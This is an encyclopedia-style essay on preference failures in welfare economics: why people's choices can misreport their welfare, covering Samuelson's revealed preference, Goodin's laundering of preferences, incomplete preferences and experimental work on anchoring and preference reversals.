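# Preference failures: when people's choices are a poor guide to their welfare

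## What it takes to read welfare from choices

A preference failure occurs when a person's choice doesn't reveal a preference that could indicate her welfare, because she has no such preference, her preferences are incoherent, or her choice doesn't reflect them. The concept is used in welfare economics, which judges policies and markets by how well off they leave people, and in the philosophy of well-being. Preference failures matter because they make it unreliable to infer what is good for people from what they choose. Anyone who relies mainly on behaviour makes this inference, such as an economist estimating what a price rise costs households, an official weighing the benefits of a new bus line, or an engineer training a computer system on what its users click.

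Reading welfare from choices takes two inferences. Suppose a city offers each resident either a free bus pass or £40 in cash, and Maria takes the pass. An analyst infers that she prefers the pass to the cash, and from this that she is better off with the pass than she would have been with the cash. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, calls this the received view in welfare economics: people choose only what they prefer, and getting what they prefer makes them better off, so every choice provides a measurement of welfare. As Hausman describes the same picture in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, people rank their alternatives, choose the highest-ranked one that prices and other constraints allow, and are better off the higher it ranks. The aim of policy is then to move people up their own rankings.

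### Preferences and rankings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". The comparison distinguishes preference from desire because, as Hausman points out, a person can desire two things but cannot prefer each to the other.

Logicians usually start from the relation "at least as good as", which they write ≽, and define the others from it. Maria prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if she holds A at least as good as B and does not hold B at least as good as A. She is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if she holds each at least as good as the other. Two conditions then turn scattered comparisons into a ranking:

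- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Maria is indifferent between the pass and the cash only if she has compared them and judged them equally good, so she can lack a preference without being indifferent, and her preferences are then incomplete. Transitivity rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

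When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, an analyst can rank the options, allowing ties, and give preferred options higher numbers. Economists call these numbers utilities. Only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. Requiring people to rank every option is still demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knows she prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose without ever deciding how she ranks the other four.

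### Samuelson's proposal

Economists once explained choice as the pursuit of pleasure, and they took a preference as a sign of which option would bring more of it. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should study only the order in which people rank their options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and define preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. A revealed preference, in the sense that grew out of this work, is the ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on her choices.

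According to a short biography, Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson set out to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, and he worked out when an observer can tell. Suppose a shopper spends £24 a week on coffee and cake, at £2 a cup and £2 a slice. She buys 8 cups and 4 slices. Then coffee goes up to £3 and cake down to £1, and she spends the same £24 on 6 cups and 6 slices. That basket would also have cost £24 at the old prices, so she could have bought it then but chose the other one. Her old basket now costs £28, which is more than she has. By Samuelson's reasoning, the new prices have made her worse off (strictly, no better off, since a single choice cannot rule out that she likes both baskets equally). If she had bought 5 cups and 9 slices instead, an observer could not tell whether she was better or worse off. That basket would have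 cost £28 at the old prices, so she could not have afforded either basket when she bought the other.

Such verdicts make sense only if her choices do not contradict one another. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions: if a person chooses X when she could have had Y, she must not choose Y and reject X when both are available again. She would violate the axiom if she picked A from A and B, but picked B from A, B and C. The first choice implies that she prefers A to B and the second that she prefers B to A, although the only change was the addition of C, which she did not choose. Unless she is indifferent between A and B and picked at random, no single ranking is consistent with both choices.

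Yet the pattern can be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea (A) rather than go home (B). On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine (C), and he goes home. In another of its cases, a dinner guest named Erna takes no dessert when the only fruit left is one apple, but would take the apple if there were also an orange. The visitor has learned something about his host, and Erna follows a rule of manners that applies only to the last piece of fruit. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Sen (1993) concluded more generally that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

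An analyst can try to rescue the axiom by redescribing the options. Erna turned down "the last apple" and would have accepted "an apple with fruit to spare", and since these are different options, her choices do not conflict. But if every difference in circumstances makes a different option, nobody ever faces the same option twice, so no choices could violate the axiom or support a prediction. The analyst therefore has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, and he cannot infer this from her choices.

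Later results made the method far more powerful but did not remove this need. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts how Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a further restriction on choices yields everything the theory of ordinal preferences implies about consumer demand. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict unobserved ones. The predictions are good only if the same ranking underlies both sets of choices. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee on Monday for the taste and tea on Tuesday to keep her nerves down before a meeting. Her tastes have not changed, but an observer who has recorded only the drinks may think they have. Inferring preferences from choices therefore assumes that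 the person has a consistent ranking of the options and that it stays the same across contexts and from one day to the next.

### What the chooser believes

Reading welfare from choices also assumes that the chooser knows what she is choosing. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, having mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that she likes eating wasabi this way will predict her later choices badly. Beck, who takes this case from Thoma too, traces the argument behind it to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman. If preferences were nothing but choices, information about choices would be enough to settle what a person prefers. But a choice comes from a preference and a belief together, and the observer sees only the choice. Eating the spoonful is equally consistent with liking wasabi and knowing what is on the spoon, or with loathing wasabi and not knowing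 it is there.

The objection resembles Sen's point about consistency. In both cases, the analyst needs to know something about the chooser's mind before he can learn anything else from the choice. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thought its defenders had turned a legitimate concern that economics be testable into a mistaken ban on referring to subjective states.

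Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replied that the argument establishes less than this. She granted that beliefs have to come in, but only in describing the options the person is choosing between. On this approach, Sam chose avocado cream, because that is what she thought was on the spoon, and an economist who describes her options this way can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour. The reply may well save the theory, but it is little help to an analyst with a record of what people ate or bought, who must still find out what Sam thought she was eating. It also doesn't save the analyst's conclusion about Sam's welfare, because she preferred avocado cream but got wasabi.

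Part of this dispute is about what economists mean by "preference". In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend the view that preferences are real phenomena that science infers but does not observe, like electrons. On the rival view, a preference is only a redescription of behaviour. Sources disagree about how many economists hold the rival view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most never went as far as Samuelson, while Beck finds that the theory still has considerable influence among them. But the behavioural definition helps less with judging welfare than it seems to. It makes the step from choice to preference true by definition, because choosing the pass over the cash is what preferring it means. A preference in that sense carries no information about how Maria values the pass, so the argument then depends entirely on the step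 from preference to welfare.

### From preference to welfare

That step has its own difficulty, even when the chooser knows all the facts. In an example Fanciullo takes from Hausman, Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. Whether she preferred the water depends on which of two kinds of preference Hausman distinguishes is meant. Her "overall" preference is for wine, because it covers most of what matters to her but leaves out the promise. Her "total" preference takes in everything that matters to her, including the promise, so it is for water.

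Hausman argues that when economists speak of preferences they do and should mean total preferences, since only these determine what people choose. If so, the analyst can correctly infer Jill's preference from her choice of the glass of water, but still does not know whether the water was better for her. If the analyst means overall preferences instead, the ranking is closer to what is good for Jill, but inferring it from her choice gives the wrong answer. Sen had made much the same point in the 1970s: people choose out of commitment to traditions, habits and moral maxims as well as concern for their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that preferences can serve as judgements of welfare or as the basis of choices, but apparently not both at once.

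Inferring a person's welfare from her preferences assumes that she ranks options by how good they are for her, but people sometimes rank them on other grounds. A mother may prefer to take on some harm so that her child escapes it. Her preference may be entirely rational, and an analyst could check her choice for every kind of error and find none, yet she is worse off as a result.

How serious a problem such cases pose depends on how one interprets the step. On the preference-satisfaction view, a person's welfare consists entirely in the satisfaction of her preferences. The mother is then a straightforward counterexample, and Hausman and Fanciullo both reject the view. Its defenders usually respond by counting only a narrower class of preferences, such as those a person would have if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Fanciullo notes that this does not exclude the mother's sacrifice,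 because a perfectly rational mother might make it too. To exclude it, defenders would have to sort preferences by what they are about rather than by how well she reasoned.

Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of what benefits people, a position he has also defended with the economist Michael McPherson. This evidential reading leaves open what welfare is, so people can accept it whether they think welfare consists in happiness or in food, shelter and health. It also changes how an analyst should treat other information. Suppose Maria says a year later that the pass has been lying in a drawer and that life would have been easier with the £40. On the preference-satisfaction view, her complaint matters to the verdict only if it reveals something about what she prefers or preferred. On the evidential reading, it is direct evidence against the verdict, to be weighed against the evidence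 from her choice. The strength of that evidence depends on the circumstances. Maria's choice is a good sign of what is good for her if she knew the bus routes and was thinking of herself, but a poor sign if she had never seen a timetable or wanted the pass for her brother.

### Why analysts rely on the inference anyway

The most obvious reason the inference from choices to welfare has lasted is that choices are easy to observe and are the main evidence economists have. If choices determine preferences and preferences determine welfare, then an analyst can measure welfare and estimate how a tax or a new market will affect people he has never met. Fanciullo suggests that this practical advantage may be the only motivation for the received view.

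That seems too harsh, because the inference also defers to the person. An official who ranks the bus pass above the cash because Maria took it does not have to decide how she ought to live. If he discarded some of her preferences, he would need grounds for doing so and would find it hard to avoid the charge of paternalism. Still, he defers to Maria only if he has read her ranking correctly. If he has misread it, he is imposing his own mistake on her as if it were her preference.

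Both attractions are real enough that an analyst will want to keep the inference wherever he can. Before he relies on it in a given case, he has five checks to make:

- whether the person has any preference between the options at all;
- whether a single ranking can contain all of her choices;
- whether she would choose the same way if someone described or presented the same options differently;
- whether she chose in line with her own judgement of what is better;
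- whether she grasped what the option would be like, and what she would want later.

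## Goodin's account of how choices misreport preferences

The last three of these checks are for people who have a preference but whose choice misreports it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin described several ways this happens in *Laundering preferences* (1995), a 1986 essay that he reprinted in a book on utilitarianism. In another essay in the book, *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (1995), he asks when people are the best judges of their own interests. He does not use the term "preference failure" in either essay, and his lists of cases leave out absent and incoherent preferences.

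Goodin writes as a utilitarian, someone who judges policies by how much good they do for everyone they affect. He also thinks something is good for people only if it corresponds in some way to what they want or would want. Libertarians share that starting point but treat the preferences people express now as final. Goodin thinks a person's other preferences can give officials grounds for overriding the one she expresses.

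### The best-judge principle

Liberals often hold that each person is the best judge of her own interests. Goodin separates four versions of the idea:

- The only-judge principle: her interests are whatever she says they are.
- The sole-liability principle: others can judge her interests too, but only her judgement should count, because only she suffers if it is wrong.
- The sole-responsibility principle: others can judge her interests, but doing so is her job, and she must answer for her mistakes.
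- The best-judge principle: she is usually more likely than anyone else to be right.

The only-judge principle draws on the thought that nobody else can see into a person's mind. Goodin replies that people talk about their interests to give others reasons. If Maria tells the city only that she wants a bus pass, an official can give her one without understanding why she wants it. If she says that a pass is in her interests, he has to be able to follow her reasoning, and then he could sometimes have reached the same conclusion without her. For example, anyone who knew what hiking meant to the philosopher Jack Smart could conclude that easy access to open country was in his interests, even if Smart had never said so. This shows that other people can judge someone's interests, but not that they judge them as well as that person does.

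The sole-liability principle is often factually false. A driver who pulls out to pass a tractor and misjudges the distance to an oncoming car hurts the people in that car too. Goodin allows that some things benefit a person only if she values them herself. For example, two people who make up after a quarrel because a lawyer advised it have not regained much of a friendship. But he thinks most of a person's interests do not depend on her valuing them.

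Goodin argues against the sole-responsibility principle on the grounds that holding people responsible changes what they choose. He writes that people who must choose between a bad outcome that others could blame them for and a worse one that they could deny responsibility for take the worse one "almost every time". Suppose Maria would be better off with the £40, but the city's form recommends the pass. If she takes the cash and regrets it, she has only herself to blame, but if the pass turns out to be useless, she can blame the city. So she takes the pass, and the analyst concludes that she values bus travel more than she does.

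Goodin cites psychological research for this but gives no figures, and "almost every time" is probably too strong, since people do turn down official advice. His argument only needs the effect to be common, and an analyst can look for it by comparing people's choices when they must answer for the result with their choices when somebody else must. It is less clear that such a choice misreports a preference. Avoiding blame matters to Maria, so her choice correctly reports what Hausman calls her total preference. But it doesn't show how she compares the pass and the cash themselves, which is what the city wanted to know.

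Goodin adds that the principle could justify letting people judge their own interests, but not requiring them to. He notes that British cabinet ministers used to accept responsibility for decisions without having done the calculations behind them.

That leaves the best-judge principle, which Goodin accepts as a generalisation with exceptions. Because it is a factual claim, an official can set it aside where the facts contradict it, provided somebody else would judge better.

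### Where people judge badly

The two essays list overlapping exceptions. In the essay on the best-judge principle, Goodin names weakness of will, decisions that depend on probabilities, and interests far in the future. In *Laundering preferences*, he says that people sometimes choose on incomplete information, without knowing what they will want later, or without a full and vivid awareness of the alternatives. Their choices can also reflect the framework in which they make them, or a wish to avoid responsibility.

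Goodin's main example of a misleading choice is smoking. Following the World Health Organization, he defines addiction as trying to stop using a substance and being unable to. If a woman has tried four times to quit but still buys a packet a day, he thinks her attempts to quit are a better guide to her preferences than her purchases.

Goodin observes that people who fail to act on a resolution often revise their view of their interests to fit what they did, so asking them what they want may not reveal their preferences either. A smoker who has given up trying to quit may say that she never much wanted to. Her statement agrees with her purchases, but it isn't independent evidence of what she wants, because the purchases helped to produce it.

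The typical mistake with probabilities is to think "it will never happen to me". People find it hard to identify with an accident victim lying by the roadside, so a driver can know the accident figures and still not think they apply to him. This is why a lack of information and a lack of vivid awareness need different remedies. A leaflet can supply the figures, but a driver may read it and choose exactly as he did before.

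Distant interests raise a similar difficulty, since few people can picture themselves as the frail pensioner they will probably become. But putting the present first is not always a mistake. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin says that a person would be foolhardy not to discount later benefits by at least the risk of dying before receiving them. Mid-century actuarial statistics put that rate at about 0.4 per cent for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 per cent for an Indian of the same age. When someone spends now rather than saves, an analyst therefore has to ask how much of that person's impatience such good reasons explain.

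Goodin's nearest example of choices that reflect their framework comes later in the essay, and it is an awkward one. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often said they would vote one way on public works and then voted another way at the village meeting, where they gave more weight to the community's interests. Goodin thinks people have several preference orderings and use different ones in different settings. He does not think the meeting uncovered the villagers' true interests. If he is right, a villager's private answer and her public vote may both be accurate, and there is no single preference for either to misreport.

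In another of Goodin's cases, the chooser makes no error. Everybody tries to avoid the taxes that pay for roads, dams and sewers, but each taxpayer is choosing only whether to pay her own share while others pay theirs. Goodin argues that people would choose the taxes and the public works if the choice were between everyone paying and nobody paying. An observer who infers from the tax avoidance that nobody wants the public works has mistaken the options each taxpayer was choosing between, much as the observer did when Sam ate the wasabi.

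Goodin treats whether an official would judge better as a separate question from whether a person judges badly, but he thinks officials usually would. They have no need to save face when another person's resolve fails. They plan for thousands of people, so they know that some of them will have accidents. And because public institutions outlast people, officials can take a longer view than any individual.

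His own remark about mortality undermines the last of these reasons. If it is sensible for Maria to allow for the chance that she will not live to enjoy a benefit, then an official who ignores that chance is leaving out a fact about her interests, not correcting her judgement of them. The other two reasons are better, but they show only that officials escape certain biases, not that they know how much she minds a risk or enjoys a cigarette. Goodin relies on elections to keep officials in line with people's longer-term interests, and admits that elections do this imperfectly.

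### Filtering preferences

To launder someone's preferences is to disregard some of them on grounds drawn from that person's own wider preferences. Goodin came to this idea through the problem of vicious preferences. A utilitarian who only adds up satisfactions counts a sadist's gain from cruelty in the same way as a starving man's gain from food. Chang (2000) points out in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that large numbers make this worse. However little each member of a hostile majority gains from driving out a minority, a large enough majority's total gains will exceed the minority's suffering.

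Liberals usually respond with rights, which forbid certain policies no matter how much satisfaction they would bring. Goodin classifies rights as output filters, because they remove options from the decision. He prefers input filters, which remove certain preferences before anyone adds them up.

Suppose a city asks 110 residents whether to extend a bus line into their district. Fifty want the extension, twenty object to the noise, and forty object because they despise the people who would ride in from the next district. If the city counts every answer equally, the extension loses by 60 to 50. An input filter discards the forty's answers, and the extension wins by 50 to 20. An output filter might be a right to public transport, which stops the city from refusing the extension. The twenty can then no longer block it, however bad the noise would be, and the forty can still press for the route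 with the fewest stops.

Goodin makes both of these points against output filters in a note, but his main argument is about respect. He thinks the state insults the targets of contempt when it counts that contempt as a benefit, even if a right later prevents the policy.

### Five grounds for discounting a preference

The filter is hard to justify without appealing to a standard that the person does not share. Goodin offers five grounds for it, the first of which he calls "protecting preferences from choices". This ground covers the cases of poor information, missing foresight, framework and responsibility. In these cases the choice misreports the person's preference, so an official who disregards the choice is serving the preference.

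Another ground is that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't. If she gives in, an official who counts only the preference she wishes she had is following the smoker's own ranking of her desires. Parliament of Australia's *The 'nanny state' and freedom of choice* uses this argument for policies that make smoking more expensive or less convenient, which on this view help smokers act on what Goodin calls their "preferred preferences". It adds that helping people act on these preferences may not be enough to justify an intervention.

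When nobody has stated the higher preference, Goodin thinks an official can infer it from the person's other preferences. His main case comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who describes a driver who understands the risk of an accident, pictures it vividly and still refuses to fasten his seat belt. Given the man's plans and commitments, Dworkin thinks it safe to predict an inconsistency somewhere in his calculations. The driver needs his health for almost anything else he wants to do, so an official may rely on his deeper preference for health and disregard his refusal.

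Goodin applies the same reasoning to sadists. He argues that a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because other people recognise that a man has dignity. The sadist therefore has an implicit preference for society to keep recognising that dignity, whatever policies he demands. This argument is ingenious but shows less than Goodin needs, because the sadist could want other people to keep respecting his victims in general while also wanting the state to make an exception for him.

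The remaining two grounds concern what people owe one another. The first is reciprocal forbearance, in which each person gives up her meddlesome preferences provided that others give up theirs. The second is what Goodin calls the internal logic of preference aggregation: some preferences conflict with the reason for counting preferences at all. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who held that the reason is human sympathy, which cannot require anyone to help a sadist cause suffering.

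The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had a different argument for excluding what he called external preferences, or preferences about what other people should get. He claimed that counting them is double counting, since a person's prospects would then depend on how much others like her as well as on what they want for themselves. H.L.A. Hart suggested in reply that leaving them out would be undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang finds the double-counting charge circular because it sounds right only to someone who has already decided that these preferences should not count. He thinks the basic objection is to the content of these preferences, which deny some people equal respect.

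If Chang is right, officials exclude such preferences because of a principle of equality, and would do so even if none of the bigot's other preferences gave a reason to exclude them. Goodin concedes that officials may want to launder more than a person's own preferences can justify, and that they would then have to appeal to ideals. Refusing to count the sadist's pleasure may well be right, but it doesn't show that he gets nothing from it. Only the grounds for laundering that concern a person's own errors and her preferences about her preferences bear on whether she is better off.

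### Whether laundering respects preferences

Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, treats laundering as one of two ways to reconcile paternalism with consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers are the judges of what is good for them. Whether it succeeds depends on who decides which of a person's preferences is deeper. The smoker who has tried to stop has largely decided this herself, but the driver has not. Dworkin predicts an inconsistency in the driver's calculations without finding one. A man can consistently want to live and accept small risks of death, or it would be inconsistent for him to get into the car at all. Whether his refusal is consistent depends on how much he dislikes the belt and how much he values a small reduction in risk, and the refusal is evidence of how he weighs the two. To show that he is inconsistent, an official would need to find, say,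 that he pays a good deal for airbags that reduce the same risk by the same amount.

*Utility and the Good by Robert E. Goodin* (2009), a blog summary of another of his essays, describes an approach that avoids this problem. Goodin favours judging policies by objective interests, such as life expectancy, education and employment, because officials can measure them without knowing people's mental states. A seat-belt law is easier to defend on this basis, but the defence no longer relies on what the particular driver prefers.

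Even the smoking case supports less than it seems to. Goodin uses present smokers' failed attempts to quit to guide policies that would discourage future generations from starting. But those attempts are evidence about the people who made them, and a fifteen-year-old who has never smoked has made none. *Shaping people's preferences*, a recent article on tobacco control, argues that health campaigns often try to create a preference for healthy living, so it is a mistake to defend them as serving preferences people already have. It openly defends them as attempts to shape preferences, on the ground that they promote goods useful in almost any way of life.

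Goodin suggests a practical test in which an official may override a preference if the person will later be grateful. But his own account implies that later gratitude is weak evidence. If people revise their view of their interests to fit what they have done, they may also come to approve of what an official made them do. Gratitude is more convincing from someone who asked for help beforehand.

Another objection concerns the strength of preferences. Suppose a smoker's desire for a cigarette has a strength of 8 and her wish to be free of that desire has a strength of 3. If preferences differ only in strength, the desire for the cigarette wins, and calling the weaker preference "second-order" gives no reason to favour it. Goodin accepts this in a note, crediting the philosopher Martin Hollis. He says that favouring the weaker preference requires an appeal to people's self-image and self-respect,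 or to Gary Watson's distinction between what a person values and what moves her to act. On Watson's distinction, the 8 measures how strongly the craving moves her to smoke, not how much she values smoking.

This is a reasonable answer for a smoker who thinks that smoking is ruining her life. But it adds to her preferences a view about which of them represent her, and that view can be wrong about her welfare. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may love to dance and sincerely wish he didn't. Under Goodin's rule, an official should count the wish and ignore the desire, even though the man may well be better off dancing.

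## Checking whether the person has a preference at all

When Goodin says that a choice doesn't reflect a person's preference, he assumes that she has one, but sometimes she doesn't. An analyst should first check whether she does, because correcting a choice for ignorance or weak will helps only if there is a preference to uncover.

### Three states behind the same choice

Suppose the city's form has a box for the bus pass followed by a box for the £40, and three residents tick the box for the pass. Maria prefers the pass. Tom has compared the two, finds them equally good and ticks the first box. Priya cannot rank them, because the pass would let her visit her sister more often, the cash would clear a debt, and she sees no way to weigh one against the other. She ticks the first box because the form is due. An analyst who sees only the forms will conclude that all three prefer the pass.

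The mistake can be large over a whole city. Suppose that of 100 residents, 30 prefer the pass, 30 prefer the cash, and 40 have no preference and tick whichever box comes first. The count will be 70 to 30 in favor of whichever option the form lists first.

Forcing someone to choose between two options hides both indifference and inner conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a runaway trolley. Someone may be torn between saving her mother and saving 1,000 people, and may not care whether the trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If she has to answer in both cases, each answer looks as if she ranks one option above the other.

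### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers distinguish Priya from Tom by making one of the options slightly better. Suppose the city raises the cash to £42. Priya prefers £42 to £40, but she still does not prefer £42 to the pass. If she had been indifferent between the pass and £40, she would have, because anything better than £40 is also better than something exactly as good as £40. Write A for the £40, A+ for the £42 and B for the pass:

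- Priya prefers neither A nor B to the other.
- She prefers A+ to A (A+ ≻ A).
- If she were indifferent between A and B (A ∼ B), transitivity would give A+ ≻ B.
- She does not prefer A+ to B.
- So she is not indifferent between A and B, and her preferences are incomplete.

Tom, who really is indifferent, would take the £42 at once.

The argument relies on indifference being transitive, and it may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Similarly, Priya may compare cash with bus passes so roughly that an extra £2 makes no difference, although she notices it when she compares £42 with £40. This explanation becomes less plausible as the extra amount grows. If she still cannot decide at £60, it is probably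 not because she failed to notice the extra £20. In either case, the analyst cannot conclude that the pass is worth exactly £40 to her.

Anderson (2016), in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*, defends the view that people can always compare their options. He argues that many objections to this view assume people must judge how valuable two things are before they can prefer one. If preference comes first and value derives from it, Priya does not need a common scale for visits and debts. He also thinks the small-improvement argument can be answered. But he grants that people can refuse to compare two options, and a refusal gives the analyst as little information as an inability would.

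### Why preferences are missing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether, and in how many ways, a person could complete them. Some can be completed in only one way. For example, a resident who has never seen a bus timetable may have no preference now, but would form a definite one if she read it. The analyst can resolve this by giving her the timetable and asking again.

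Other gaps may be impossible to close because the options serve values that the person cannot measure on a common scale. The Encyclopedia's example is choosing whether the pyramids at Giza are destroyed or the giant panda goes extinct. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that in some such cases neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Ruth Chang argues that they may still be comparable, because two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On both views, a person's choice of one option does not show that it is better for her.

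People may also fill a gap in their preferences differently depending on how the analyst asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in 1971, using a bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic and others concluded that people often have no stable preference and construct one when asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports a similar effect. When asked to choose, 48 per cent of 104 people picked a certain option, but only 12 per cent of 170 favoured it under a "matching" procedure, in which people supply a number that would make two options equally good.

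Random error could produce some of these reversals even if preferences were stable. Suppose a woman has a steady preference for the safer bet but makes more mistakes when pricing bets than when choosing between them. She might favour the safer bet 90 times in 100 when choosing and only 60 when pricing. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 747 experiments, allowing for such errors. In 70 to 80 per cent of the experiments, people were more likely to favour the safer option when choosing than when pricing, but 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

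However, when they linked each person's choices to her own valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. People were more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in about half the groups, and less cautious in the rest. The better data suggest that answers often do shift with the question, although a reversal does not prove that a person has no preference.

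### Orderly choices from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people who have no preference do not always contradict themselves, so an analyst cannot always find the gaps by looking for contradictions. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. A random device decided which answer would count, so either could lead to a real purchase.

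The digits carried no information about the products, but they affected how much students offered. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

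Ariely and colleagues explain how arbitrary prices can still be coherent. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a better one. Her Social Security number ends in 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle. Her preferences don't determine the answer. If she says yes, she has to value the better bottle at more than $25, and she keeps her later answers consistent with these. Her prices are then coherent with one another, although the first was arbitrary.

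To rule out that the students simply knew too little about the goods, the researchers turned to an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. They divided 132 people into three groups and asked one whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another whether they would for 50 cents, and the third neither question. Everyone then named the payment they would want for sounds of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents demanded about 40. Everyone demanded more for longer sounds, but the groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. In another experiment, small groups of students bid against one another. Bids converged within each group, but the groups that began with a high number still earned 59 cents a sound, while those that began with a low one earned 8 cents.

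In a version of the experiment with longer sounds, a higher social security number again raised the price people demanded, but it did not change how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that their milk had gone off. They may have had a settled view of how annoying the noise was without having one about how much money they should get for hearing it. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that some people could not say whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

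Later attempts to repeat the pricing result have had mixed success. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) argues that another reported failure was consistent with the original findings. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies and found weaker and less consistent effects in the later ones. An analyst should therefore not expect an arbitrary number to triple what shoppers will pay. But consistent prices still don't prove that a shopper had a preference before she was asked, because she can remember her earlier answers and stay consistent with them.

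### Detecting a missing preference

The simplest test is to let people say that they don't know. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the rankings, but not the "don't know" answers, to predict what each person would choose in a new question, and paid them based on that prediction.

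Thirty-nine per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but only in about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They did not seem to mean that they were indifferent, since 93 per cent reported indifference when they compared a gamble with itself, and "don't know" answers tended to involve pairs whose payments were further apart. Uncertainty about the odds was not mostly to blame either. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37 per cent still reported at least one gap in their preferences.

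When the same people had to choose, they contradicted themselves more. Violations of transitivity rose from 1.7 per cent of strict preferences to 4 per cent of forced choices. People also reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated when they didn't have to choose. If every reversal indicates a missing preference, 98 per cent of the participants had at least one. That is surely too many, since people also make slips and change their minds. But the reversals clustered on the questions to which other people answered "don't know", so some probably do reflect missing preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that, for simple gambles, forced choices are a fairly good guide to people's tastes. They found more missing preferences when some of the payments were hidden or hard to work out, with 76 per cent of people reporting at least one.

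Another test is whether people will pay to put off choosing. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so paying to wait suggests indecision, although someone who pays may instead expect to learn something. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people pay a small fee to postpone a choice between headsets until the end of the experiment, and 35 per cent did so at least once. They report that a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's choices better than the standard model did.

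People may also hand the decision to chance. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered participants a €15 prize for drawing a ball of the winning colour from one of two urns. One urn held a known mix of red and black balls, which changed by five balls from one question to the next. The mix in the other was unknown. Participants could pick an urn or let a random device pick for them. As in the small-improvement argument, someone who is indifferent when the known urn holds 50 winning balls should prefer it when it holds 55, so she should use the device at most once. About half the participants used it repeatedly.

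They hardly ever did so when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn, which counts against the idea that they were only comparing the options roughly. But some may have enjoyed leaving the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl added an experiment on this in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. In Nielsen and Rigotti's summary of the result, incomplete preferences explain some of the randomising and a taste for randomising explains the rest.

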